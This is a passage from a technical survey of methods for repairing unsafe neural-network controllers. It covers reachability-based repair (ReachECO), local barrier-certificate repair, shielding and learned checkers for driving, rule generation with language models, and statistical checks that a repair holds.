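The smallest total change is Δ₁ = −1. Further inequalities can preserve decisions that should not change, and standard solvers handle thousands of them. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) minimises the total change to the last layer in this way.

A last layer with few weights may be unable to satisfy many requirements at once, so *WARP* (2026) changes an earlier layer of a language network, using a linear approximation that it repeatedly updates. The REASSURE method keeps the original weights unchanged and adds small patch networks that act only in the faulty regions.

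All of these methods start from a list of inputs with acceptable outputs, which a failed proof about a control loop does not provide. In the late-braking run, the output that has to change comes more than a second before the violation. Changing it changes every later state, so the solver would need constraints for states that the original controller never reached.

### How ReachECO finds what to repair

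*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* presents ReachECO, a method that works out these constraints from a failed reachability analysis. It applies to controllers that divide the state space into a finite grid of boxes, called policy cells, and take the same action everywhere in a cell. Because the action is constant within each cell, the tool does not have to estimate the network's output, which makes the analysis more exact. ReachECO uses the forward analysis from BBReach, the method in *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022).

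ReachECO also keeps a losing set, which contains states from which it has shown that no available action can prevent a violation. At first this may hold only the unsafe states themselves. The method then works as follows:

1. **Push the boxes forward.** Each box of states lies in one cell, so its action is known. ReachECO over-estimates where that action leads, then cuts the result along the cell boundaries.
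2. **Collect the failing boxes.** A box fails if its action might lead into the unsafe set before the next decision, or into the losing set at that decision.
3. **Look for a safe continuation.** For each failing box, try other actions and keep those that are safe for one step.
4. **Backtrack if there are none.** Go back to the box that led to the failing one and look for actions that are safe for two steps. If that fails too, go back again and look for three. Every box that an action might lead to must have a safe action of its own.
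5. **Extend the losing set.** If every available action from a box leads entirely into the losing set, add the box, and the rest of its cell if the same holds there.
6. **Combine the constraints.** Choose one action per cell so that every failing box has a safe continuation.
7. **Check again.** Resume the forward analysis from the earliest step that the changes could affect.

ReachECO saves time by merging boxes that fall in the same cell, but merging can cause false alarms. When a merged box fails, ReachECO repeats that step without merging before it repairs anything.

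Step 6 is difficult because separate failures can require different actions in the same cell. For example, one box might have to steer left around an obstacle and another right. ReachECO stores every safe continuation it finds so that a solver can choose among them, with preference given to those close to the original controller. If no choice satisfies all the constraints, ReachECO moves some of the conflicting ones a step further back and looks for an earlier intervention. Constraints that have reached the starting states cannot move further back, and ReachECO never drops them, though it may drop older constraints that can still move. If the constraints on the starting states contradict each other, it returns "unknown".

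### One backtrack in cruise control

The cruise-control benchmark for ReachECO has simpler rules than the example in earlier sections. The car ahead keeps a constant speed, the gap must stay above zero, and the controller decides every 0.1 seconds. Full braking reduces the closing speed at 100 metres per second squared, which is about ten times the acceleration of gravity and far more than a real car can achieve. At a closing speed of *v*, the car needs a gap of more than *v*²/200.

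Suppose the gap is 3.4 metres, the closing speed is 20 metres per second, and the original controller does not brake.

| Time (s) | No braking | Full braking from 0.1 s | Full braking from 0 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.4 m | 3.4 m | 3.4 m |
| 0.1 | 1.4 m | 1.4 m | 1.9 m |
| 0.2 | −0.6 m (crash) | −0.1 m (crash) | 1.4 m |

The state at 0.1 seconds fails because the next step ends in a crash. Even full braking from there would not prevent it, so ReachECO adds the state to the losing set and backtracks to 0 seconds, where it needs to find two safe steps. Full braking at 0 seconds leaves a gap of 1.9 metres and halves the closing speed to 10 metres per second. A second step of full braking reduces the closing speed to zero, with 1.4 metres left between the cars.

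The stored constraint does not require that second step. Without the step, the gap would still be 0.9 metres at 0.2 seconds, and this search does not need to check any later time. If coasting then led to a crash at 0.3 seconds, the next forward pass would find it and start another repair.

The late-braking run from earlier sections would take many more backtracks. If each box is a single state and ReachECO is given only the unsafe set, the first failing state is at 2.3 seconds. The search has to go back 12 steps, to 1.1 seconds, to find a state from which braking keeps the gap above 10 metres until 2.4 seconds. The forward pass then finds a new violation just before 2.5 seconds, and a second search goes back to 1.0 seconds, the last moment when braking can prevent a violation.

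### The circuit patch

The tests of ReachECO used differentiable weightless controllers. These are trained with gradients, like other neural networks, but their layers consist of small lookup tables instead of weighted sums. Each table turns six yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output, so the finished controller is a digital circuit.

A repair adds a second circuit beside the controller's own. This circuit detects whether the current state lies in a repaired cell, using comparisons that the controller already makes. If so, it looks up a stored correction and adds it to the controller's output. In all other states it adds zero, so the decision is unchanged. The two circuits run in parallel, and the repair adds no delay.

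Exact weights matter for the proof. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* notes that tools for repairing weights usually search over continuous values and then round them, so the network that runs may differ slightly from the one the solver verified.

### What the proofs cover

The developers proved three properties of ReachECO:

- **Soundness.** If ReachECO returns a controller, no run from the starting states enters the unsafe set for the number of steps certified. If the analysis found a set that contains all later ones, this holds forever.
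- **Termination.** ReachECO always stops, with either a certified controller or "unknown". This requires finitely many cells, actions and time steps, and a solver that finds a joint repair whenever one exists.
- **Completeness relative to the abstraction.** Suppose some choice of one action per cell would pass the same analysis, without merging, from every starting box. If ReachECO tries every action, it will then return a certified controller.

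ReachECO's completeness is limited. It can miss a repair that makes the controller safe in reality if the over-estimates in the analysis are too loose to show this. Trying every action is also usually too slow, and with a shorter list, completeness covers only repairs that use actions on the list or keep the original ones.

None of the three properties guarantees that the repair is as small as possible. Finding the smallest repair is computationally hard even in simpler settings, so the solver searches for a smaller change for at most 60 seconds and then returns the smallest it has found.

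If the guarantee is sound, every run from the certified starting states meets the safety requirement, so the repair cannot make a previously safe run from those states unsafe. Other qualities, such as comfort, could still get worse.

### Results in cruise control

ReachECO's developers trained five cruise controllers, which crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 simulated runs. The starting states covered gaps of up to 100 metres and about 96% of the states from which the car could still avoid a crash. ReachECO repaired all five controllers and proved them safe with no time limit. Their average reward also rose from 2,434 to 3,861, largely because a crash carries a heavy penalty.

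The table compares ReachECO with REASSURE and the retraining methods from the previous section. Some methods received the exact losing set, which is easy to calculate for this benchmark but not for most systems. The last column shows the share of states in which the controller's output changed.

| Method | Given the exact losing set? | Time (s) | Proved safe? | Behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
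| ReachECO | Yes | 2 | Yes | 8% |
| Supervised retraining, same controllers | Yes | 25 | Yes | 97% |
| Supervised retraining, ReLU networks | Yes | 1,760 | Yes | 48% |
| REASSURE, one ReLU network | Yes | 88 | Not established | 1% |
| ReachECO, braking only | No | 19 | Yes | 13% |
| STLGym, ReLU network | No | 47 | No | 41% |

REASSURE changed the least, but it started from a network that crashed in only 13% of runs, compared with an average of 25% for the five controllers. The verifier could not handle the patched network, so its safety is unknown.

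Even without the exact losing set, ReachECO had a strong hint, because its developers let it try only full braking, which is the right rescue in this benchmark. They restricted it because some searches had to look at least 11 steps ahead. With 11 possible actions at each step, that gives about 285 billion sequences, even if each action leads to a single box. An engineer working on a plant with no obvious emergency action would not have this shortcut.

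Learning the losing set during the search also cut the average time from 163 seconds to 29 on a smaller version of the benchmark, with gaps of up to 30 metres and all 11 actions. With the exact losing set, the average was 3 seconds, because ReachECO never had to look more than one step ahead.

### Results in docking and obstacle avoidance

Docking2D is the spacecraft problem that CORA left unresolved, with a larger set of starting states and different controllers. In Car2D, a car has to steer around two obstacles. ReachECO certified every controller in both benchmarks.

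| Controller | Policy cells | Cells changed | Time | Lookup tables in controller | Lookup tables in patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, braking only (average of five) | 6,700 | 153 | 19 s | 1,273 | 211 |
| Car2D | 40,000 | 39 | 42 s | 1,969 | 76 |
| Docking2D, first | 690 million | 5 | 15 min | 6,860 | 50 |
| Docking2D, second | 690 million | 0 | 23 min | 6,894 | 0 |
| Docking2D, third | 690 million | 3,309 | 65 min | 6,878 | 6,415 |

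Of the three docking controllers, only the third broke the speed limit in simulated runs from the starting region, in about 24% of them. Its repair patched less than 0.001% of the cells but nearly doubled the size of the circuit. A very unsafe controller can therefore need so many patches that training a new one makes more sense. A simpler scheme, which patches every cell that might lead to a violation even if no run can reach it, would have needed at least 120,000 extra lookup tables.

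The certified docking controllers do not show that ReachECO is a better verifier than CORA. CORA had to analyse an ordinary network that the competition supplied, while ReachECO's developers chose a type of controller that is easier to analyse. They also gave the search a simple backup controller that suggested safe actions.

The Car2D controller never failed in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the analysis reported a possible violation at the third time step. The simulated runs almost never reached some of the repaired cells. The developers could not tell whether the repair removed a rare failure that sampling missed or changed harmless behaviour to satisfy a loose over-estimate. In both cases, the small change made it possible to prove safety for all the starting states.

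### Repairing a certificate when a new obstacle appears

ReachECO requires the unsafe states to be specified in advance, but a robot patrolling a mine may encounter a new obstacle after deployment. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case by repairing an existing safety proof in the region near the obstacle.

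The proof is a barrier certificate, a function *B* that assigns a number to every state *x* and meets three conditions:

- *B*(*x*) ≤ 0 in every starting state.
- *B*(*x*) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- *B*(next state) ≤ λ*B*(*x*) in every state that is not unsafe, where λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

A run starts with a value of zero or less. By the third condition, the next value is also zero or less, and so is every later one, so the run can never enter an unsafe state. Engineers therefore only have to check single steps rather than long chains of sets.

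For the cruise-control car, the quantity 10 + *v*²/10 − gap illustrates the idea. At a gap of 25 metres and a closing speed of 10, it is −5. It turns positive once the car can no longer brake in time, and a controller that always brakes in time keeps it at zero or below. A full certificate must meet a stricter test, because the third condition also applies to safe states that no run reaches.

Lv and colleagues represent the certificate as a neural network. When an obstacle appears, they draw a box around it and keep the old controller and certificate everywhere else. In their main experiments, the box extends beyond the obstacle by twice its width on each side, so an obstacle from 2 to 3 metres gets a region from 0 to 5 metres. The repair inside the region has three stages, and each runs only if the one before it fails:

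1. Keep the controller and reuse an earlier certificate, stretched or shifted to fit the new region. Change only its last layer, which is again a problem with linear inequalities.
2. Adjust the controller as well, using the amount by which the inequalities still fail as the training error.
3. Train a new controller and certificate for this region only.

The inequalities apply at grid points, and a safety margin based on how fast the functions can change extends the result to the states between them. Reachability analysis then finds where runs enter and leave the region, and a final check confirms that the old and new certificates are compatible there.

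### Local repair against retraining and shielding

Lv and colleagues tested four small control problems (B1, B2, mountain car and a pendulum), adding five obstacles to each, one after another. Local repair succeeded in all 20 cases, with a median time of 29 seconds. Retraining the controller and certificate from scratch for the whole state space succeeded in only 3 cases within the two-hour limit, all with a single obstacle.

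The last two columns compare the total computing time of local repair and shielding for 200 runs with three obstacles. Shielding checks actions while the system runs and overrides dangerous ones.

| Problem | Retraining, first obstacle | Local repair, first obstacle | Local repair, later obstacles | Local repair, 200 runs | Shielding, 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14–15 s | 96 s | 573 s |
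| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 11–54 s | 115 s | 159 s |
| Mountain car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 28–29 s | 379 s | 1,010 s |
| Pendulum | over 7,200 s | 932 s | 83–86 s | 1,102 s | 1,841 s |

The first obstacle took the longest on every problem except B2, where the second took slightly longer. The first stage failed for the first obstacle on all four problems, when the original certificate was the only template available. Once a repaired region existed, its certificate usually fitted the next region, and the first stage was enough in 15 of the 20 cases. For the pendulum, the first repair took more than 15 minutes, during which the system would have to stop or use some other protection.

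Local repair's advantage over shielding depends on how long the obstacle stays. With one obstacle, local repair has lower total overhead after roughly 50 runs for B1 and 130 for the pendulum, assuming shielding adds about the same overhead in every run. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that shielding is the better choice for an obstacle that soon moves away.

Retraining from scratch is a weak baseline, since an engineer would more naturally start from the existing controller and certificate. Lv and colleagues did try higher learning rates, but these made every retraining run fail. After five obstacles, the locally repaired controller's average reward was 16.2% lower than that of the original controller, which did not have to avoid them.

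The size of the region affects whether the repair works. At 60% of the default margin, the repair failed on all four problems, probably because the controller had too little room to turn away. At 140%, the first stage was never enough, and two problems needed local retraining.

### Limits of the guarantees

ReachECO's benchmarks have two or four state variables. Verification alone can handle more, and CORA verified a quadrotor with twelve in 33 seconds. But a grid for the quadrotor with 20 intervals per variable would have about 4 × 10¹⁵ cells. ReachECO examines only the cells that runs might reach, but their number can also grow quickly, and each failing box can start its own search.

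Another restriction is that the controller must have a fixed action for each cell, which most of the networks in earlier sections do not have. An engineer could replace such a network with a table, as causal repair does, but the proof would then apply only to the table. Certificate repair works with ordinary networks but needs a valid certificate to start from. Its guarantee also covers only the moments when the controller makes a decision, whereas ReachECO also checks the time between decisions.

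Both methods need a correct model of the plant. A proof that assumes braking at 5 metres per second squared does not hold for a car whose worn brakes deliver 3.85, and ReachECO's cruise-control proof does not cover the case where the car ahead brakes. Lv and colleagues assume the robot's sensors report the obstacle correctly. Engineers can allow for such errors, for example by analysing every braking strength between 3.85 and 5 or by enlarging the obstacle in the model. This makes the over-estimates larger, so the method has to change more of the controller or may find no repair that it can prove safe.

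## Repairs outside the network

Engineers sometimes cannot change the network. It may have billions of weights, it may belong to a supplier who keeps the weights and training data private, or the system may need a fix before anyone can retrain the network. They can instead check the network's decisions before these reach the plant, or adjust the rules and settings of the software around it.

Shaw and colleagues cite a distinction between repairing software and healing it, which means returning a running system to a correct state. A checker that overrides a network's bad decision only heals the system, because the network would make the same decision again in the same state and the checker would have to override it again.

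### Replacing an unsafe action

Shielding puts a checker between the network and the plant. At every step, the checker predicts the result of the network's chosen action. It lets an acceptable action through and replaces an unsafe one. Slides from Carnegie Mellon University (2020) recommend a checker simple enough to verify and note that it also needs protection against failures and attacks.

For the cruise-control car, the checker can use the earlier condition that the gap must be at least 10 + *v*²/10 metres. Before each decision, it tests whether the condition would still hold after another 0.1 seconds without braking, and brakes if it would not. In the late-braking run, it would therefore brake at 1.0 seconds, just in time.

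The checker must act before avoidance becomes impossible. If it waited for the gap to fall below 12 metres, it would step in at about 1.9 seconds and change nothing, because the network would already be braking fully by then. It also needs a correct model and correct measurements. With the worn brakes from earlier sections, it would have to act at 23 metres. If it shared a distance sensor that reads 3 metres too high, it would brake at a true gap of 17 metres, and the gap would shrink to 7 metres.

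Shielding uses computing time in every run, which is why local certificate repair eventually cost less in the comparison by Lv and colleagues.

*SIEGE* (2023), an earlier approach, combines several controllers instead of overruling one. It groups a system's states by how well they satisfy the system's requirements, and predicts how well upcoming states will satisfy them. These predictions guide how the system chooses or blends the controllers' decisions. This can help when the controllers make different mistakes, but not when they all make the same one, such as braking too late.

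### Learning when to brake, and how hard

City traffic offers no simple formula for the last moment to brake. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *ADReFT*, therefore train a checker on failed tests. They argue that repairs in the development environment are slow and do not reach cars already sold. Their checker is a separate network of 17 megabytes that plugs into an existing driving system. It handles each moment in four steps:

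1. **Read the scene.** A transformer takes in the position, heading and size of every nearby object, along with the points of the planned path.
2. **Score the danger from 0 to 1.** The score also depends on the driving system's own decision, so a hazard counts as less dangerous if the car is already braking hard.
3. **Choose a strength.** A second output picks one of ten levels, from 0.8 (strong throttle) to −1 (full braking).
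4. **Merge the two commands.** The new level replaces the original command only if the danger score exceeds a threshold and the new level is more cautious.

Training has two stages because a failed test does not show when the run became dangerous. In the supervised stage, Cheng and colleagues label a moment as dangerous if it falls in the three seconds before a collision or if the nearest object is less than a metre away. The checker learns to recognise these moments and respond with full braking.

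That makes it too harsh, so a reinforcement learning stage adjusts the choice of strength and leaves the danger score alone. The checker replays the tests and earns a reward at each step:

(1 − danger) × (1 − ½ |original command − new command|)

The checker loses 10 points for a collision. Suppose the danger is 0.2 and the driving system outputs a throttle of 0.4. Braking at −0.6 earns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, while releasing the throttle earns 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The checker therefore learns to intervene gently unless doing so leads to a crash.

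Cheng and colleagues tested it in simulation on Roach, which makes driving decisions with a single network, and Pylot, which has separate modules. Each had 200 runs that ended in a collision and 200 safe ones, covering turns, junctions, motorway exits and merging. The rule-based baseline acts when the time to collision is too short. The emergency-braking baseline brakes whenever the situation looks unlike normal driving. In the table, "broken" means a safe run became unsafe, and the last column gives the average change to the command on a scale from 0 to 2.

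| Method | Roach: fixed | Roach: broken | Pylot: fixed | Pylot: broken | Change to command (Roach, Pylot) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADReFT | 90.5% | 5.5% | 78.5% | 2.5% | 0.77, 0.72 |
| Rule-based correction | 58.0% | 3.0% | 42.0% | 1.5% | 1.11, 0.91 |
| Emergency braking | 56.5% | 7.5% | 34.5% | 4.5% | 1.67, 1.69 |
| Random commands | 27.0% | 6.5% | 16.5% | 2.5% | 0.78, 1.20 |

ADReFT fixed far more collisions than either baseline, with smaller changes to the driving. New searches for failures also found fewer when the checker was active. ADReFT takes 3.4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 25 for Roach and 89 for Pylot. However, Cheng and colleagues built both baselines themselves, partly from methods meant for other driving systems.

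The headline figures of 85% and 76% are the share of failures fixed minus the share of safe runs broken. This subtraction makes sense only because half of the test runs were failures. If Roach failed in 1% of drives and the same rates applied, the checker would fix about 90 failures in 10,000 drives and cause about 545 new ones. The balance in real driving is probably better, since the safe test runs came from the same risky manoeuvres as the collisions. Still, a checker for a system that rarely fails needs a very low rate of harmful interventions.

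For Roach, the reinforcement learning stage cut the broken share from 12% to 5.5%. For Pylot, it fixed more collisions but raised the broken share from 0% to 2.5%. About half of the moments the checker flagged as dangerous had a "safe" label, although the labels are crude.

The tests gave both driving systems and the checker the true positions of all objects, so they provide little evidence about failures in perception. The checker is also an unverified neural network, so it lacks the main advantage of a simple shield.

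### Handing control back to the network

ADReFT can only slow the car down, and sometimes that is the wrong response. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) describes a simulated car that was slowing for a red light when a vehicle from the side moved into its path. Under the original network, the car braked harder and crashed. With three short corrections, it sped up from 7.3 to 8.2 metres per second and got past. Removing either of the first two corrections caused a collision.

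Their method divides the states that are still safe into three groups:

- From a feasible state, the original network will stay safe on its own.
- From a recoverable state, the network would eventually fail, but corrections can bring the car back to a feasible state.
- From the remaining states, no correction can do so.

Suppose the cruise-control network always starts braking at a gap of 18 metres, which is safe at a closing speed of 8 metres per second but fails at 10. The starting state, with a gap of 30 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, is recoverable because braking for the first 0.4 seconds cuts the closing speed to 8. The network can then take over, and the smallest gap is 11.2 metres.

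Guan and Li freeze the original network and train a second one that adds corrections to its output. Two other networks estimate whether the current state is feasible and whether it is recoverable. A gate switches the corrections on when the state appears recoverable but not feasible, and off once it appears feasible. Training favours corrections that return the car to a feasible state quickly.

They compared this with reinforcement learning that changed all the original weights, on 1,708 urban driving scenarios.

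| Method | Unsafe scenarios repaired (of 244) | Safe scenarios kept safe (of 1,464) | Unsafe scenarios afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network with corrections | 117 (48.0%) | 1,451 (99.1%) | 140 |
| Retraining all weights | 111 (45.5%) | 871 (59.5%) | 726 |

Retraining tripled the number of unsafe scenarios, while the added corrections reduced it by 43%. But retraining was at the same disadvantage as in the ISAR comparison, because it used only scenarios in which the original network drove unsafely.

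Guan and Li prove that their method keeps the car safe after any disturbance that leaves it in a feasible or recoverable state. The proof assumes exact knowledge of both sets and a plant without randomness. The experiments used neural networks to estimate the sets, and 13 safe scenarios became unsafe. The corrections were active 1.2% of the time in the originally safe scenarios and 39% in the unsafe ones, so the original network still controlled the car most of the time, even in the scenarios where it had failed.

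### Writing a driving rule from a recording

*FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write short driving rules for Apollo, which engineers can read more easily than a trained checker. The rules are written in µDrive, a small language in which each rule has a trigger, optional conditions, one or more actions and an optional end. For example, one rule is triggered when the car enters a junction. If the light is green and an obstacle is within 20 metres, the rule sets the cruising speed to 30 kilometres per hour until the car leaves the junction. Such rules change the settings of Apollo's planner without changing its neural networks.

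FixDrive starts from a recording of a failed run and an STL requirement. It finds the moment the violation begins and an earlier near miss, when the robustness value first falls to a chosen threshold, normally 15. It then sends a picture of each moment to GPT-4 Turbo, an older model. The pictures show the road from above, with the surrounding vehicles and their speeds. A text prompt adds the weather, the broken requirement and Apollo's current settings. A fixed output format ensures that the answer is a valid µDrive rule, though not necessarily a useful one.

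The threshold matters for the same reason as the timing of a shield. In the late-braking run, a threshold of 15 selects the 0.5-second mark, when the car can still avoid the violation, while a threshold of 5 selects about 1.5 seconds, when it is too late. FixDrive found a working rule within ten attempts for all eight test scenarios at a threshold of 15, but for only five at a threshold of 5 and six at 30. Sun and colleagues chose 15 on these same scenarios, so it may work less well on others. The threshold's unit also depends on the requirement, so 15 means 15 metres for one and 15 kilometres per hour for another.

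The table covers the eight scenarios. REDriver, an earlier tool, adjusts Apollo's planned path while the car drives. The last column gives the share of 20 generated repairs that removed the violation.

| Problem | Apollo: runs passed | REDriver: runs passed | FixDrive: repairs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash after failing to yield at a green light | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Crash after failing to yield at a stop sign | 0% | 0% | 50% |
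| Enters a junction on yellow | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Enters a junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% |
| Stuck behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Too fast in fog or rain | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mishandles a traffic jam at a junction | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 15% |

On average, 51% of the repairs worked, but only 18% did when the model received the text without the pictures. Repairs that worked passed in every repeated run, so an engineer can generate several and keep one that passes in simulation.

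Sun and colleagues put the cost at $0.08 per violation, plus up to 15 minutes of analysis. But the $0.08 covers only one query. With a success rate of 15%, an engineer would need about seven queries on average, which is still very cheap at roughly $0.50, and would have to simulate each suggestion.

Sun and colleagues also applied all 22 generated programs to 269 standard Apollo scenarios. With the programs, Apollo completed 253 journeys, including all 244 it had completed without them. Accidents fell from nine to eight. The car drove faster on average and spent less time standing still, but its estimated energy use rose by 11% on one map and 33% on another. The comparison did not check for traffic-law violations, so the programs could have caused some.

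In the crash at the green light, Apollo had wrongly predicted that the other vehicle would not get in its way. The generated rules make the car keep larger distances, which gives it more room when such a prediction is wrong, but they do not correct the prediction.

A later study, *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (2026), also limits language models to a fixed grammar. It uses them to correct safety rules for a lane-following system so that the rules' verdicts better match the system's behaviour. The study compares eight model variants but describes its observations as preliminary.

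### When driving rules conflict

Adding rules raises the problem of which rule should take priority, which car makers already had with hand-written rules. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020) studies cars in which separate functions handle cruise control, traffic signs, pedestrians and emergency braking. These functions can issue conflicting commands, so an ordered list of rules decides which one controls the car. In one failure, the rule for following a faster car came before the rule for speed limits, so the car ignored a speed-limit sign.

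Their tool, ARIEL, repairs such lists in a loop:

1. Rank the conditions in the rules by suspicion. ARIEL uses a version of the Tarantula formula that considers which rule was active at the moment of failure and gives severe failures more weight.
2. Change one or more suspicious conditions, by altering a threshold or operator or by moving a rule up or down the list.
3. Run all the tests. Keep the new list unless an earlier one is at least as good on every requirement and better on one.
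4. Repeat until one list passes every test.

For the speed-limit failure, ARIEL swapped the two rules and made the sign rule apply at a greater distance.

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested ARIEL on two industrial systems, each with 204 rules. It fixed all the failing tests in each of 20 attempts, taking an average of 5 hours for the first system and 11 for the second. A random search that could also make several changes at once succeeded within 16 hours in 12 attempts on the first system and 5 on the second. But the first system had only nine tests and the second only seven, and the same tests were used to guide the repair and to judge whether it had succeeded.

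The engineers who had built the systems found the repairs understandable and said they could not have worked them out by hand. They themselves nearly always suggested adding a rule, which ARIEL cannot do. But they agreed that changing existing rules is better where possible, because long lists of rules are hard to maintain and new rules can introduce new faults. This concern applies to FixDrive, which adds rules after every failure.

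### The price of intervening

A checker can make a car safer by stopping it, but frequent stops make the car less useful. *AutoAgent0* (2026) measures this trade-off with a system built around frozen driving networks. A separate detector looks for objects that the driving network may have missed, and a rule-based checker scores each planned path. If no path is good enough, a language model picks a recovery manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, steering around an obstacle or reversing. The checker also tests this manoeuvre, and the language model revises it if it fails.

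The table shows what each part added to a driving network called SparseDriveV2, on simulated routes with unusual hazards.

| Version | Routes completed successfully | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With checker | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With checker and separate detector | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |

The checker alone prevented most collisions but slightly reduced the number of successful routes, because it often left stopping as the car's only option. Recovery manoeuvres got more cars to their destination than stopping did, but with almost three times as many collisions. Part of the overall gain probably came from better sensing, since the driving network used only cameras and the full system also used lidar, which measures distances with a laser.

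Passengers would notice the interventions. The full system still triggered a recovery about 20 times per kilometre. On a second benchmark, the system raised the success rate of the same driving network from 48.8% to 63.6%, but the comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0. The language model also takes seconds to choose a manoeuvre, so the car must be able to wait safely. It can do this when it is stuck behind an obstacle, but not in the last second before a crash.

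The developers suggest training the driving network on the interventions. Each one records a state in which the network's plan was unacceptable, often with an alternative that worked. A checker could then protect the car now and supply examples for repairing the network later.

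## Checking that a repair holds

A repaired controller can pass every test that exposed the fault and still fail on its next drive. Engineers can use six checks to look for weaknesses in a repair, from re-running a stored failure to proving the whole system safe again.

### Six checks in order

Suppose a repair makes the late-braking cruise controller start braking at a gap of 20.5 metres instead of 18. Braking from a closing speed of 10 metres per second shortens the gap by 10 metres, so the smallest gap is 10.5 metres and the run that failed before now passes.

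1. Re-run the failing tests. Engineers should first run the old controller again, because a failure that does not recur cannot show that the repair worked. The repair fails this check if the gap still drops below 10 metres, or if the car avoids the original violation and commits another later in the run.
2. Re-run the passing tests. Any failure here is a regression. For example, the new weights might also weaken the braking at lower speeds from 5 to 3 metres per second squared. A car closing at 8 metres per second would then come within 9.8 metres, where it used to stay 11.6 metres away.
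3. Draw fresh tests in the same way as the old ones. The warning sign is a lower safety rate on the new tests. If the old suite happened to contain no closing speed above 10 metres per second, a fresh test at 12 would reveal a smallest gap of 6.1 metres.
4. Search for violations near the old ones. A falsification tool starts from the old failing input and varies it slightly. Here, raising the closing speed from 10 to 10.5 metres per second is enough to bring the gap down to 9.5 metres.
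5. Test the other requirements. A car can keep its distance by braking so often that it never reaches its destination. Engineers can evaluate most other requirements on runs they have already recorded, without simulating anything new.
6. Verify the system again if there is a suitable model of the plant. A proof for the old weights does not cover the new ones. If the new proof fails, the verifier may have found a real violation or only a false alarm. Certified repair includes this step.

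The second check is more useful if it compares robustness values as well as verdicts. A run whose robustness falls from +5 to +0.1 still passes, but a slightly different input could make it fail. ContrRep, which scored repairs only by total passes, broke up to 36% of the passing tests in one setting.

The number of new tests should depend on how rarely the old controller failed. A controller that fails on one random input in 277, as the magnet controller did, would pass 300 random tests about a third of the time. Passing 300 tests is therefore very weak evidence that a repair worked. About 830 tests without a failure would be needed to make such a result unlikely at the old failure rate.

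### Overfitting to the test suite

The third and fourth checks are needed because a search keeps whichever candidates score best on its tests. Some score well because they fix the fault, but others only suit those particular inputs, a problem known as overfitting.

Studies of ordinary program repair show that a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the output of GenProg, an early repair tool, on 105 bugs. GenProg had patches that passed all the tests for 18 of the bugs, but correct patches for only 2. Most of the incorrect patches from the tools in the study amounted to deleting functionality. Similarly, a repair to a cruise controller could satisfy a rule about distance by never letting the car move.

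Language models produce better patches, but a patch that passes its tests can still be wrong. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied patches that had passed the tests of a popular coding benchmark. Of these patches, 7.8% failed the developers' full test suites, and 29.6% behaved differently from the developers' own fix, although different behaviour is not always wrong.

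There is less evidence for learned controllers, because several experiments, including SpectAcle's repair test, did not use fresh tests. AutoRepair's results are fairly reassuring, since the selection rule that did best on the repair runs also did best on fresh ones. A repair that has to suit 10,000 runs can depend much less on the peculiarities of any one run.

A long search using a small test suite can find a repair that passes every test but still fails on other inputs. If a search tries 2,500 candidates on 100 tests, as ContrRep did with its shortest list, and each candidate would fail on 5% of inputs, each has about a 0.6% chance of passing all the tests. If their failures were independent, about 15 candidates would pass, and the search would return one of them with a safety rate of 100%. Real candidates resemble each other, so the number would differ, but the returned candidate's score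 would still be partly due to luck.

Engineers can check that a repair holds by dividing their tests into three groups. They use the first to guide the search for repairs, the second to choose between finished repairs, and the third to give the final score. If they use a failed test from the third group to improve the repair, that test belongs to the first group from then on.

### How much 100 clean tests prove

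If a controller fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that it passes *n* independent random tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For 100 tests, *p* is 2.95%. A controller that fails on about one input in 34 would therefore still get through the whole suite one time in twenty. For large *n*, the bound is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. To get the bound down to 1 in 10,000, engineers need

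*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

tests without a single failure. The table assumes three seconds per test, the average speed in the SpectAcle experiments, on one machine.

| Fresh tests, no failures | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Simulation time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 5 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 50 minutes |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 25 hours |
| 299,572 | 0.001% | 10 days |

If one test fails, the same bound of 1 in 10,000 requires a larger suite of about 47,400 tests. Engineers have to choose the suite's size in advance, because adding tests until the result looks good would make the bound too optimistic.

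The bound does not hold if the tests guided the repair. The formula assumes that the controller was fixed before anyone drew the tests, whereas a search picks the controller because it passes them. Repeated attempts cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose engineers make ten repairs, each of which fails on 3% of inputs, and run each on its own set of 100 fresh tests. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one repair passes all its tests is about 39%.

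Inputs from a falsification tool cannot count towards the bound, because the tool selects them for being difficult. Like a safety rate, the bound applies only to the conditions tested, so 30,000 failure-free tests with good brakes give no bound for a car with worn brakes.

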